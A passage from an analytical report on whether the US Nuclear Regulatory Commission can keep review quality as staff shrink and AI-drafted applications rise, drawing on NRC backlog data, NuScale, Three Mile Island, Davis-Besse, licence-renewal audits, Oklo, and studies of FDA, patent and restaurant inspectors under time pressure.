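| July–September 2025 | 98 | 111 | 192 |
| October–December 2025 | 100 | 41 | 256 |
| January–March 2026 | 145 | 124 | 278 |
| April–June 2026 | 113 | 79 | 310 |

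A 43-day government shutdown explains much of the jump at the end of 2025, but not the later growth. In the first half of 2026, plants submitted 258 requests and staff completed 203.

Staff still finished 93.5 per cent of the latest quarter's reviews on the schedule they had given the plant, but they may find this harder to keep up. In September 2025 the open requests amounted to about five months' work at that quarter's pace. By June 2026 they amounted to nearly 12 months' work, and the target for completing a review is also 12 months. Completions vary a lot between quarters, so this is only a rough guide. But if the backlog keeps growing, a typical request will still be waiting its turn when it reaches its target date. Staff could then meet the target only by working faster or spending less time on each request, so a growing queue can later lead to less thorough reviews.

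New reactors account for far fewer cases, but each takes far more work. At the end of June the NRC had seven open licensing cases for them, up from four in September. It was also handling restarts at three closed plants and expected an influx of applications for power uprates over the next four years.

Recent reviews have been quick. NRC staff accepted the Tennessee Valley Authority's application to build a small reactor at Clinch River in July 2025 and issued the final safety evaluation in June 2026, several months ahead of schedule. The review of Long Mott, a four-reactor plant in Texas, was on course to take 18 months. An NRC official credits AI with helping to shorten reviews (Graham, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, 2026).

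Both of these are applications for construction permits, which rest on a preliminary design. The companies must submit the final design before they can operate, so some of the hardest questions may come up then. Staff sent no formal questions about construction permits between April and June 2026, although they sent 103 about fuel facilities. Audits and earlier meetings may have already answered their questions, or staff may have asked less. The figures don't show which.

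### Fewer reviewers

The NRC had 2,885 employees in January 2025, according to its *August Senate EPW Request*. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (September 2026) reports that the agency lost about 500 on net, roughly a sixth of its staff, from July 2024 to June 2026. Most of the losses were voluntary retirements. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told the Senate in May that many of those leaving were senior specialists and that "interns and fellows" would replace them.

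Departures from the NRC have slowed. Of the 357 people who left in the first nine months of the 2026 fiscal year, only 68 left between April and June. The agency hired 55 people in that quarter, but that figure may include the roughly 50 summer interns it took on. If it does, the agency hired hardly any permanent reviewers. Even a good recruit cannot immediately replace someone who has reviewed accident analyses for 20 years.

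Congress gave the NRC new powers in 2024 to hire people directly, pay them more and award bonuses. GAO found that by July 2026 the agency had used only the bonuses, giving a total of $335,000 to 18 people. Officials said they first needed to finish a reorganisation and work out which skills were missing, but the planning tool for this was late. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reports that the NRC had also implemented none of the nine recommendations marked as priorities a year earlier.

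The White House has proposed cutting another 196 full-time posts in the 2027 budget. In the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Hearing to examine NRC's proposed FY 2027 budget* (2026), one senator defended the move toward a smaller staff, predicting that efficiencies would let fewer people do more licensing work in less time. Clinch River gives that prediction some support, but the amendment backlog so far counts against it.

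### Where the time went at NuScale

The review of NuScale's first small reactor design shows how much work a novel design can take. *Lessons-Learned from the Design Certification Review* (Bergman, 2021), the company's account, reports that the review took 41 months and more than 250,000 reviewer hours. NuScale made about two million pages and about 100 gigabytes of test data available for review or audit, and the NRC's advisory committee held about 40 meetings.

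The application itself ran to 12,000 pages, according to *Lessons from NuScale's Design Certification Process* by the Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for faster licensing. The review hours average about 21 hours per page of the application, but only seven or eight minutes per page of everything NuScale made available, so reviewers evidently sampled the supporting material. If AI lets a company triple that material, reviewers will probably spend no more hours on it and see a smaller share.

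If a specialist spends 1,500 hours a year on reviews, the 250,000 hours spent reviewing NuScale's design over 41 months were full-time work for about 50 people. Fitting the same hours into 18 months would take about 110. A shrinking agency is unlikely to find that many people for each of several novel designs at once, so it can meet the 18-month deadline only if these designs need much less review than NuScale's did.

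### Is writing the bottleneck?

Faster drafting will produce many more reactor applications only if drafting is what holds them up, and judging by NuScale's figures, it probably isn't. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the company spent more than two million hours developing the information for its application, or over 160 hours per page. Writing a page takes far less time than that, so most of the hours must have gone into design, calculation and testing.

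In the Department of Energy's comparison for its AI demonstration, a human team needs four to six weeks to write a 208-page document. If the team has five people, six weeks is 1,200 hours, or about 6 hours a page. At that rough rate, writing 12,000 pages would take about 70,000 hours, less than 4 per cent of NuScale's total. Even if revisions tripled that figure, an AI that wrote the whole application instantly would save only about a tenth of the work.

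The regulator's experience was similar. When NuScale applied in December 2016, it had not finished the required piping design or some important tests, according to the NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022). Tests of the emergency cooling system's valves then led to many design changes during the review. Staff kept a list of 29 especially difficult issues. Some arose because the design or its supporting evidence was incomplete, and better writing would not have resolved those.

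The same thing is still happening on a smaller scale. The NRC has postponed decisions on reports from two reactor developers, Oklo and Terra Innovatum, partly because of changes made during the review. It has postponed others because Terra Innovatum was concentrating on different licensing work. AI drafting could help a small company that has too few people to write everything at once.

AI could also help with routine updates. When NuScale shared a draft of its next application, NRC staff noticed that several chapters were incomplete or still did not match the new design (NRC, 2022). A language model could quickly revise a chapter to fit a design that engineers have finished. If they haven't finished it, the model may still produce a chapter that looks complete, and reviewers would find the gap later than if the chapter had been left blank.

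Writing probably takes up a larger share of the work on replies to the regulator's questions and on licence amendments, particularly routine ones that other plants have already made. NuScale asked for 60 days to answer each question and met that limit about 70 per cent of the time. With AI it might have answered sooner, which would have helped the schedule but given reviewers less time between replies. Growth from AI is therefore more likely to show up first in amendments, replies and supporting documents than in the number of new reactors.

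### Has the flood arrived?

There is no good evidence yet of a flood of AI-drafted nuclear applications. Plants submitted 30 per cent more amendment requests in the first half of 2026 than in the second half of 2025. AI could explain the rise by making requests cheaper to prepare, but the shutdown may also have led plants to hold requests back until January, and owners have other reasons to file more, including the restarts and the general push for nuclear power. The NRC's totals do not separate AI-drafted requests from the rest. Most of the seven open cases for new reactors come from projects that were under way before the drafting tools were much use.

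Scientific publishing has seen a surge in submissions. Researchers use the website arXiv to share papers, usually before peer review, and moderators check whether each one is suitable to post. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, according to the site's announcement *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Moderators were also seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". From 1 October, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, which it described as a stopgap response to AI.

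So arXiv limited how many papers each author could submit, which spared its moderators from choosing between a longer queue and a quicker look at each paper. Submissions still rose by another 4 per cent in October, to a record 42,152, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This may be because the cap doesn't limit the number of authors. One month is too short to judge the cap, and submissions might have risen more without it.

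A doubling like arXiv's is unlikely in nuclear licensing, because posting a paper is free, while a reactor developer needs a site, a design, fuel and investors. The NRC expected its review of Long Mott alone to cost $10.4 million. Cheaper drafting removes only a small part of the developer's total cost. Limiting the number of applications wouldn't help the NRC much either, because a single applicant can overload its reviewers with one very long document.

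### The cost of slow review

Reformers point out that slow review also does harm. NuScale's application cost more than half a billion dollars to develop and review, and Bergman argues that much of the effort went on matters with little bearing on safety. One example was radiation shielding where pipes pass through the reactor building's walls. Earlier applicants had left the details until the final design, but NRC staff wanted more detail from NuScale. The Breakthrough Institute adds that NuScale needed 17 exemptions, partly because the rules are written for large conventional reactors. Plant owners would also have to seek an exemption to use the number of control-room operators NuScale recommends.

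Delay can also cause deaths if the reactor would have replaced a coal plant. A 300-megawatt reactor that runs 90 per cent of the time produces about 2.4 terawatt-hours a year. Suppose, for illustration, that air pollution from coal kills 20 people per terawatt-hour. Each year of delay would then cause nearly 50 deaths, and cutting a review from 41 months to 18 would prevent more than 90. This is a serious argument for reform, but a regulator can easily overlook it because nobody can name the people who died because of the delay.

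The argument depends on the reactor being ready to build and on what it would replace. If the company is still testing its valves, a faster review does not bring the opening forward. If the reactor would displace gas, or meet new demand from data centres, the benefit is much smaller. The long NuScale review also included more than arguments about pipe shielding. It dealt with the possibility that boron, which absorbs neutrons, could become unevenly spread through the cooling water and let the chain reaction start again after a shutdown.

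The gains from speed also shrink as reviews get shorter. Under the same assumptions, cutting a 12-month review to nine months would save about 12 lives, and only if those three months were delaying construction. The case for faster review was therefore stronger when a design spent 41 months with the NRC than it is now that staff can evaluate a construction permit in under a year.

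## What does the history of nuclear licensing show about review under pressure?

American reactor regulators have faced deadlines, staff shortages and surges in workload before. The comparison with AI drafting is imperfect, because people wrote all the documents then. A long analysis took months to write, so its length was some evidence that its writers had done the work. But reviewers still have to decide what to check and whom to believe, and they have made those decisions badly in the past.

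Accident statistics can't show directly whether reviews are getting worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careless reviews doubled the chance of a serious accident from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 per reactor per year. With 94 reactors, the chance of a decade without a serious accident would fall only from about 91 to 83 per cent, so such a decade would be likely either way.

The evidence comes mostly from investigations, which usually begin after something has gone wrong. A reviewer who catches a mistake early rarely prompts an investigation, so the episodes below probably make regulators look worse than they usually were.

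### The first surge

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. American utilities ordered about 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967, many of them far larger than any then running. According to Samuel Walker, a former historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 per cent between 1965 and 1970, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent, so the caseload per employee rose to nearly five times its earlier level. The average construction permit review lengthened from about a year to more than 18 months.

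Staff handled only part of the extra work by making applicants wait longer. They must also have become more efficient or spent less effort on each case, and probably did both, since many of the applications described similar plants.

The AEC responded partly by standardising the paperwork. In 1972 it issued a standard format for safety analysis reports, which set out what applicants should put in each chapter. The NRC followed in 1975 with the Standard Review Plan for reviewers. For each part of an application, the plan lists what to examine, the criteria for accepting it and the steps of the review. It also gives sample wording for the conclusion that the reviewer should be able to reach.

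These documents made reviews more consistent and helped new staff do competent work. They also allowed applicants to write applications, and reviewers to write favourable evaluations, that followed the required format but showed little thought about the particular plant.

More uniform paperwork couldn't resolve the hardest technical question of the time, whether emergency cooling would work. In a very large reactor, a molten core might break through the containment, so safety depended on getting water to the core before it melted. In 1970 and 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model, and most of the water escaped through the broken pipe before it reached the simulated core. The AEC replied that the model was too unlike a real reactor to prove the systems would fail, but it held hearings that lasted more than a year and adopted stricter rules at the end of 1973.

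By then the AEC had approved many large reactors. The surge contributed to the problem because applications arrived faster than researchers could test the assumptions in them. But more reviewers would not have helped much with this, since no one had yet done the experiments that could have answered the question.

### Three Mile Island

The reactors that the AEC approved during the surge included the second unit at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which received its construction permit in 1969 and its operating licence in 1978. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and about half the core melted. Walker's *Three Mile Island* calls the accident the most important event in the first fifty years of American nuclear power regulation.

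President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island. The Kemeny Commission found the NRC "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had not given overall safety primary consideration. It also criticised the agency for labelling problems that affected several plants "generic". Once staff had applied the label, they could finish licensing an individual plant without solving the problem.

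This is an easy way for a busy agency to keep to its schedule, and it can be sensible. If 20 plants share a question about valves, having 20 review teams answer it separately wastes effort. But each team can then truthfully say that the question is someone else's responsibility, and the plants may start up before anyone has answered it.

Licensing staff had also focused mainly on the sudden rupture of a large pipe and, according to the President's Commission, had paid too little attention to small leaks like the one from the stuck valve. A plant that can survive a large break may not survive a small one, because a small break can confuse operators for hours, while a large one leaves them little to decide in the first few minutes.

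At Three Mile Island, a control-room light showed only that the system had signaled a valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The valve was stuck open, and coolant leaked through it for more than two hours. During that time, the operators cut back the emergency cooling that would have protected the core. Their written procedure for a stuck valve did not state that they would keep losing coolant until they closed a second valve behind it.

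A reviewer could have checked every pipe-break calculation in the application and still missed this problem. To find it, someone would have had to consider a small leak from the valve together with the indicator light, the procedure and the operators' likely response. Licensing staff divided these matters among specialists, and some of the matters received little attention from anyone.

The NRC also had a warning from a real plant. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio, and operators also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and suffered no serious damage. Neither the NRC nor the manufacturer made sure operators at similar plants learned from the incident.

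The pressure to license plants therefore seems to have done harm mainly by affecting what the NRC chose to examine. There is less evidence that staff rushed their review of calculations. Lack of expertise also contributed, since the agency had many engineers who understood pipes but few people who studied operator behavior.

The NRC accepted much of the criticism. It stopped issuing new operating licences for several months, drew up a long plan to improve training, control rooms and procedures, and published an expanded Standard Review Plan in 1981. It continued its licensing hearings while it re-examined its rules, and NRC lawyers later cited that decision as a precedent for not suspending other proceedings.

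### Davis-Besse

In the autumn of 2001, the NRC had months to consider one question about one plant, again Davis-Besse, and its specialists discussed the matter at length with the owner. They still missed what GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) describes as the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

The reactor there sits in a steel vessel. The vessel's 80-ton lid, called the head, is about six inches thick, and metal tubes called nozzles pass through it. In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina had revealed large cracks running around several nozzles. If such a crack went all the way round, the pressure inside the vessel could force the nozzle out, and cooling water would escape through the hole.

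In August the NRC asked the owners of the 12 reactors most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The owners had plans to meet that date for all but two of the reactors. One of the two was Davis-Besse, whose operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002.

FirstEnergy supported its request with written assurances about the condition of the head and what its staff had seen during earlier shutdowns. Some of these assurances were false. Boric acid deposits from the cooling water had prevented staff from inspecting much of the head. In 2006 FirstEnergy admitted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and agreed to pay $28 million. The NRC had already fined the company $5.45 million.

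In November 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down by the end of the year. They did not issue the order, because FirstEnergy agreed to shut the reactor down on 16 February 2002 and take extra precautions until then.

After the shutdown, FirstEnergy removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the head and found three cracked nozzles. While repairing one of them, workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple, a chance discovery according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. Acid leaking from the cracks had eaten through the carbon steel, probably over several years, and left only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick to hold back the water. The lining, which was not designed for this, had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking.

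#### The dispute over the delay

The NRC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, concluded in December 2002 that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The inspector general also found that the agency seemed to have started requiring absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant, although the legal standard is reasonable assurance of safety.

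The Commission rejected nearly all of this. Meserve (2003), replying as chairman in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, said the relevant experts had unanimously found no significant safety concern that ruled out a few more weeks of operation. The request to plants had always allowed owners to justify a later date. The cracks also turned out to be of the type and size that staff had predicted. Nobody at headquarters had known about the corrosion, so Meserve called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision with that knowledge. He conceded only that staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and made sure they understood the extra precautions.

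Meserve had a fair point about hindsight. The staff made a good prediction on the question they had been asked, but the plant was in far worse condition than that prediction implied, because the cracks were only part of the damage. Meserve also relied on the fact that the inspector general had not challenged the staff's assessment of FirstEnergy's information, but some of that information was false.

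GAO's consultants also concluded that the staff's risk estimate understated the danger and that its uncertainty, which nobody had analysed, was large enough to make the figure of doubtful value. Even the understated figure was above the level of risk that the NRC generally accepts. Staff had no guidance for shutdown decisions, so they borrowed their procedure from the guidance for licence amendments. They did not publish their reasons for more than a year, and by then it was hard for an outsider to tell how they had weighed the evidence.

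#### Warnings inside the agency

NRC staff already had evidence of the damage. During a refuelling shutdown in 2000, an inspector based at the plant had seen a photograph of rust and boric acid on the head. Inspectors also knew that acid deposits were clogging air monitors. They did not realise what these signs could mean, and did not fully report them to colleagues who might have understood them.

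The agency had also rated FirstEnergy a "good performer" throughout the years when the corrosion was probably spreading. GAO found that this reputation led to fewer inspections and fewer questions. Good operators deserve less scrutiny than bad ones when inspectors are scarce, but the rating at Davis-Besse depended partly on inspections that had failed to recognise the problem.

Misplaced trust and lack of skill therefore explain the failure better than workload does. The time pressure came from the approaching shutdown deadline, and the staff's deliberations were not especially hurried. Tracing FirstEnergy's account of the head back to the photographs from 2000 would have shown that the two did not match. British inspectors call this kind of check a deep thin slice.

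The NRC was more self-critical about the missed corrosion than about the delay. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* reports that an internal task force made 51 recommendations and that senior managers endorsed all but two. The agency required more thorough examinations of reactor heads and trained its inspectors to recognise damage from boric acid. NRC management also accepted that its conduct during the 2000 shutdown showed an "institutional failure", according to *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (Bell, 2004).

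The NRC resisted broader changes. GAO wanted specific guidance on when to shut down a plant and a better way to detect when an operator's standards were slipping. The NRC replied that its guidance was sufficient, and that looking so closely at how a company ran its plant would amount to managing it. It also complained that GAO had not acknowledged how heavily a regulator must rely on companies to provide complete and accurate information. GAO added a passage to its report about the companies' duty to provide such information, but warned the NRC not to place "undue reliance" on that duty.

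### Copied text in licence renewals

The NRC relied on applicants in the same way when it reviewed older plants. An American reactor's initial licence lasts 40 years. To renew it for 20 more, owners have to show that they can manage the ageing of parts such as pipes and the reactor vessel. In the mid-2000s, an application typically took two years and $20 million to prepare, and the NRC's review took 22 months and $4 million. By April 2007 the agency had renewed the licences of 48 of the country's 104 reactors.

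The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's License Renewal Program* (2007) examined how well staff had documented this work. The auditors took 458 passages from the NRC's reports on 13 applications. All dealt with operating experience, meaning what had actually happened to the equipment at the plant and in the industry, and whether the owner's programme for managing it had worked. The auditors then compared the passages with what the applicants had written. Their counts break down as follows:

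| What the NRC's passage contained | Passages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the review method, or no specific support for the conclusion | 159 | 35% |
| Text identical or nearly identical to the application | 191 | 42% |
| Other passages that relied mainly on the applicant's account | 97 | 21% |
| Details of the review and independent support for the conclusion | 11 | 2% |

The first two groups together make up the 76 per cent that the auditors described as lacking substantive comments from the NRC.

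At the Millstone plant in Connecticut, for example, the owner had a programme to find pipes that flowing water was wearing thin. The owner wrote that the number of pipe replacements had "generally trended downward over the past several years" because of the programme. The NRC's report repeated this sentence word for word, without quotation marks, after a statement that the project team had reviewed operating experience. Readers would naturally have taken it for the team's own finding.

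The audit acknowledges that the reviewers may have examined the replacement records and found the owner's sentence accurate. But nobody could tell from the report whether they had, not even the NRC's own advisory committee, whose members told the auditors that they relied on these documents.

#### The coatings at Oconee

The audit also found a case in which the problem went beyond wording. Oconee's owner applied for renewal in July 1998, stating that minor failures of the coatings inside the containment had been observed and repaired. By then the plant's database of faults had six entries for degraded coatings, and two more appeared before the NRC renewed the licence in May 2000. By 2003 there were 20. NRC inspectors reported that they "verified" the coatings programme, but they did so by reading its description and talking to an engineer at the site.

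Reviewers told the auditors that searching such databases took too long or was too hard to learn. The auditors had never used the databases, but at each of two sites they learned the system and searched the records of three plants in about five hours, and they found several matters that deserved follow-up questions. A review lasts 22 months, so lack of time does not explain the omission well.

The auditors blamed weak management. Managers said they expected staff to use their own words, and some also expected them to search the databases. But the team's handbook did not require either, and managers had no way to check whether staff had done so. Some reviewers thought industry-wide experience was already well known and that the owner was responsible for reporting anything unusual about its own plant.

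A rule about documents made copying from the application more tempting. Managers told the headquarters review teams not to take the owner's papers away from the site, because the NRC might then have to make them public. The reviewers had to write their reports from notes and memory, and the application was the most convenient text to hand. Some reviewers took documents anyway. Inspectors from the NRC's regional offices worked under different guidance and could take copies.

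#### The NRC's defence

NRC management agreed with seven of the eight recommendations and promised to introduce, by the end of April 2008, new standards for writing reports and controls on how staff reviewed operating experience. Its reply is attached to a filing by the Vermont Department of Public Service (2008), which wanted assurances about the pending review of the Vermont Yankee plant. Vermont asked NRC staff to search the owner's fault records themselves and to mark any text they took from the application.

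Campaign groups asked the Commission to suspend four renewal cases until it had overhauled the process. Of the audited passages, 42 per cent were nearly identical to the applications, not the 97 per cent the groups claimed. The higher figure covers every passage without independent support.

Lawyers for the NRC staff opposed the request, arguing that the audit had found a problem with documentation and no threat to safety. They pointed out that it covered only one aspect of some of the ageing programmes at each plant. They attributed much of the repetition to the NRC's own long guide to acceptable ways of managing ageing. Applicants copy from the guide, so reviewers who repeat an application are often repeating the agency's own words.

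That explanation is reasonable for general descriptions of how pipes corrode. It works less well for the claim that replacements were falling at Millstone, because that claim was about one plant. The failure to search the database at Oconee was a gap in the checking itself, regardless of what the reports said about it.

The lawyers' broader defence was that applicants submit their information under oath, and the NRC can revoke a licence over a material false statement. The Commission had already endorsed relying on this information and "auditing that information as appropriate". Some reliance on applicants is unavoidable, but neither an oath nor the NRC's rule on complete and accurate information gives much protection when an owner has overlooked its own fault records.

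In October 2008 the Commission refused to suspend the cases, with one commissioner, Gregory Jaczko, dissenting in part. The audit shows that a reviewer can turn an applicant's claim into an official finding with almost no sign of having checked it. It does not show that any renewed plant was unsafe, and the auditors chose their sample by judgement, so its percentages cannot simply be applied to all renewals. The applicants in these cases had spent years on their documents. If a language model had based the sentence about Millstone's pipes on another plant's application, an NRC report that repeated it would have looked the same.

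### Oklo

The renewal reviews involved familiar plants and an established guide. In September 2007, the same month as the audit, the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2007) warned that a wave of applications for new reactors would strain the agency's resources. Companies applied to build more than two dozen, but most abandoned their plans, and only the two at Vogtle in Georgia have entered service. The agency received its first application to build and run one of the new generation of small, non-water-cooled reactors only in 2020.

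Oklo, a Californian start-up, applied to build a 1.5-megawatt reactor called Aurora at Idaho National Laboratory. Its application was short and unconventional. The company argued that such a small and simple machine needed far less analysis than a large power station, which is sensible in principle because there is much less radioactive material to release. NRC staff still needed to know why the worst accident Oklo had considered was the worst credible one, and which parts of the plant had to work to keep people safe.

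Oklo's application reached the NRC in March 2020 and passed its acceptance review in June. NRC staff decided to settle a few basic questions before starting the full technical review, and sent Oklo formal requests for information. They judged that Oklo's replies, including two further reports in 2021, still left significant gaps. The NRC denied the application on 6 January 2022.

The staff had concluded that they could not tell whether Aurora was dangerous, and they left Oklo free to apply again. Oklo said it would keep working with the agency, and in September 2022 it submitted a plan for a new application.

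Volume and undue trust played little part in this outcome. Both sides lacked experience with this kind of reactor, and some supporters of advanced reactors blamed the NRC for holding a tiny design to expectations it developed for much larger ones. The complaint has some merit, but an applicant that wants credit for a simpler design still has to show that it makes the usual accidents impossible or harmless.

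The refusal is encouraging because staff did not fill the gaps with their own assumptions or accept the company's confidence in place of analysis. But it was easier than many refusals would be, because Oklo had not begun building the plant, no town was waiting for its electricity, and the missing analysis concerned the most basic question in the application. Even so, the NRC took 19 months to refuse the application after accepting it for review, a month longer than the 18 it now aims to take for a complete review.

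## Do reviewers with less time per case make worse decisions?

Davis-Besse and Oklo are single cases, so they can't show how often time pressure leads to a bad decision. Agencies that decide thousands of similar cases allow better comparisons, and the most useful studies cover medicines, patents and restaurant hygiene. Aviation has no comparable statistics, but it has a well-documented example of a regulator responding to overload in another way, by handing part of the review to the company.

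### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in return for faster decisions. The agency spends the money on reviewers and risks losing it if it misses the deadline for more than one application in ten. It has six months to review a drug that could be a significant advance. It had 12 months for most other drugs at first, and has had 10 since 1997.

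*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) used data on 1,034 drugs to show that the deadlines clearly changed when the FDA made its decisions. Under the six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month the rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. Older applications show no such peak. For ordinary drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when Congress shortened the deadline, which is hard to explain by anything other than the deadline.

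It is much less certain whether the approvals were also worse. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons. FDA officials disputed the data in a letter the same year. Carpenter then repeated the analysis with new co-authors and a longer series of drugs. Among 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, those approved in the last two months had 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal and 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning, the most serious warning on an American drug label.

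These figures are imprecise because withdrawals are rare. If 2 in 100 of the other drugs were later withdrawn for safety reasons, an odds ratio of 6.92 would mean that about 12 in 100 of the drugs approved near a deadline were too, but the study's margin of error runs from about 3 in 100 to 39 in 100.

The FDA's side did not accept the new version either. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that it contains clear errors and omits obvious confounding variables, other differences between the drugs that could explain the result. After correcting the data and adding the missing variables, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Lanthier and Nardinelli had signed the 2008 letter, so they were defending a position, but FDA staff were well placed to know the agency's dates.

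Even with perfect data, a difficult drug may take longer to review and also be more likely to cause problems later. Carpenter and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing similar drugs, but they could match them only on recorded features. The drugs approved near the deadline also did not necessarily get less time, since a drug approved in the tenth month had twice as long as one approved in the fifth. If the deadline did harm, it was probably by rushing the end of the review.

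There is some evidence for that. FDA staff settle the wording of a drug's label, including its warnings, late in the process. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, staff raised concerns about having too little time for this. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an outside advisory committee. At the NRC, the corresponding work would be closing the last open questions and writing the safety evaluation.

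The FDA also got more money for reviewers along with its deadlines, while the NRC has received its targets while losing staff. If the FDA's deadlines did make its decisions worse, they did so under better conditions than the NRC's.

### Patent examiners with half the time

The evidence on patents is stronger. American patent examiners get a set number of hours for each application, and that number falls by about 10 to 15 per cent with each promotion to a higher grade. Frakes and Wasserman (2017) tracked individual examiners as promotions reduced their time. Their main analysis covers almost 1.2 million applications and about 9,000 examiners.

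Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners do not simply receive better inventions. The table shows the time allowed per application in one of the simplest fields and one of the most complex. The last column shows the change in the share of applications granted across all fields, after accounting for examiners' years of experience.

| Examiner's grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Grant rate compared with GS-7 |
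|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | +2.6 points |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | +3.3 points |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | +4.9 points |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | +6.6 points |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions | 11.0 | 25.3 | +8.4 points |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | +10.3 points |

Without the adjustment for experience, the rise from bottom to top is 18.6 points. Both the adjusted and unadjusted rises are large relative to the office's overall grant rate of 68 per cent.

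The obvious rival explanation for the rise in the grant rate is looser supervision, because in the last two promotion steps examiners gain the right to sign decisions without a senior colleague's approval. But the grant rate had already risen by 6.6 points before then, so looser supervision could account for at most a little over a third of the adjusted rise. The idea that examiners become more lenient as they age doesn't fit well either. Frakes and Wasserman found that the grant rate jumps on promotion and then tends to drift down if the examiner stays in the same grade long enough. At GS-14 it ends up more than 5 points below its starting level.

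The higher grant rate probably reflects worse decisions, not a correction for junior examiners rejecting too much. Examiners with less time did less of their own searching for earlier inventions, and the patents they granted were less likely to succeed at the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar standards but spend more on each application.

As their hours fell, examiners also rejected fewer inventions as obvious. To make such a rejection, an examiner usually has to find several documents and show how a skilled person would have combined them, which takes longer than finding one document that already describes the invention. Many of the worst faults in a safety case likewise show up only when someone compares several documents, as with the valve, the indicator light and the written procedure at Three Mile Island.

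### Food inspectors late in the day

Restaurant inspections are much shorter, so Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, could examine what happens within a single working day. They analysed 12,017 inspections in Alaska and two counties elsewhere in the United States. Inspectors recorded 3.73 per cent fewer violations for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day, which would be about 11 per cent fewer after three hours. They also recorded 5 per cent fewer when a visit might run past their usual finishing time.

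The two effects seem to have different causes. As the day went on, inspectors made shorter visits and found fewer violations per hour, which suggests fatigue. When they risked finishing late, they left sooner but kept up their pace, which looks more like wanting to get home.

Inspectors protected the most important checks to some extent. The risk of finishing late had no detectable effect on citations for critical violations, the kind most directly linked to illness. Fatigue seemed to reduce even these citations, by about 2.9 per cent an hour, but that estimate is only weakly significant.

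Each extra violation inspectors found at one restaurant also led them to record about 1.7 per cent more at the next, even though it was a different business. A run of clean kitchens therefore made them less strict. The NRC's rating of FirstEnergy as a good performer at Davis-Besse seems to have had a similar effect over several years, though that good impression was at least of the same company.

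An inspector may record fewer violations because the kitchen was cleaner rather than because they missed something. Makofske (2020), in *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, studied Las Vegas casinos, hotels and malls where one inspector often checks several restaurants in a single visit. The same restaurants received 31 per cent more citations for critical violations when they were inspected first than when they were inspected later and had some warning.

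This could explain part of the decline that Ibanez and Toffel found, if restaurants in their sample also warned one another. It is less likely to explain all of it, because many inspectors travel between separate sites. In an earlier version, *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2017) also checked whether inspectors leave cleaner places until later, and concluded that this did not cause the decline. Sending a second inspector to the same kitchens an hour later would settle the question, but the study did not do this.

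Their most quoted figure, that inspectors could detect 11 per cent more violations, depends on managers completely removing the effects of fatigue and late finishes and doubling the extra strictness that follows a bad inspection. Better schedules alone would therefore produce a smaller increase.

### Which decision is easiest?

Pressure doesn't always make people lenient. Ibanez and Toffel mention a study of eight judges who became more likely to refuse parole as they worked through their cases, and less likely after a meal. Critics have since pointed out that the order of the cases was not random and that prisoners without lawyers tended to come just before the breaks, so hunger may have had little effect. But a shift toward refusal is plausible, because refusing parole leaves things as they are.

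Patent examiners find it easier to grant a patent than to reject an application, because the law presumes that an application deserves a patent unless the examiner can explain why it doesn't, and granting one requires almost no justification. Similarly, food inspectors find it easier not to write up a violation.

The formal rule for nuclear reviewers is the opposite. The applicant has to demonstrate safety, so a reviewer who runs out of time should refuse. But a refusal needs a written explanation that will withstand a challenge from the company, and the NRC took 19 months to refuse Oklo's application. Accepting a plausible chapter without asking another question is usually less work.

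### Handing the work to Boeing

A regulator with too few reviewers can also let the company do some of the reviewing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long done this. Boeing, for example, pays and manages the employees who check its designs on the agency's behalf. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that doing all the work itself would take the agency about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

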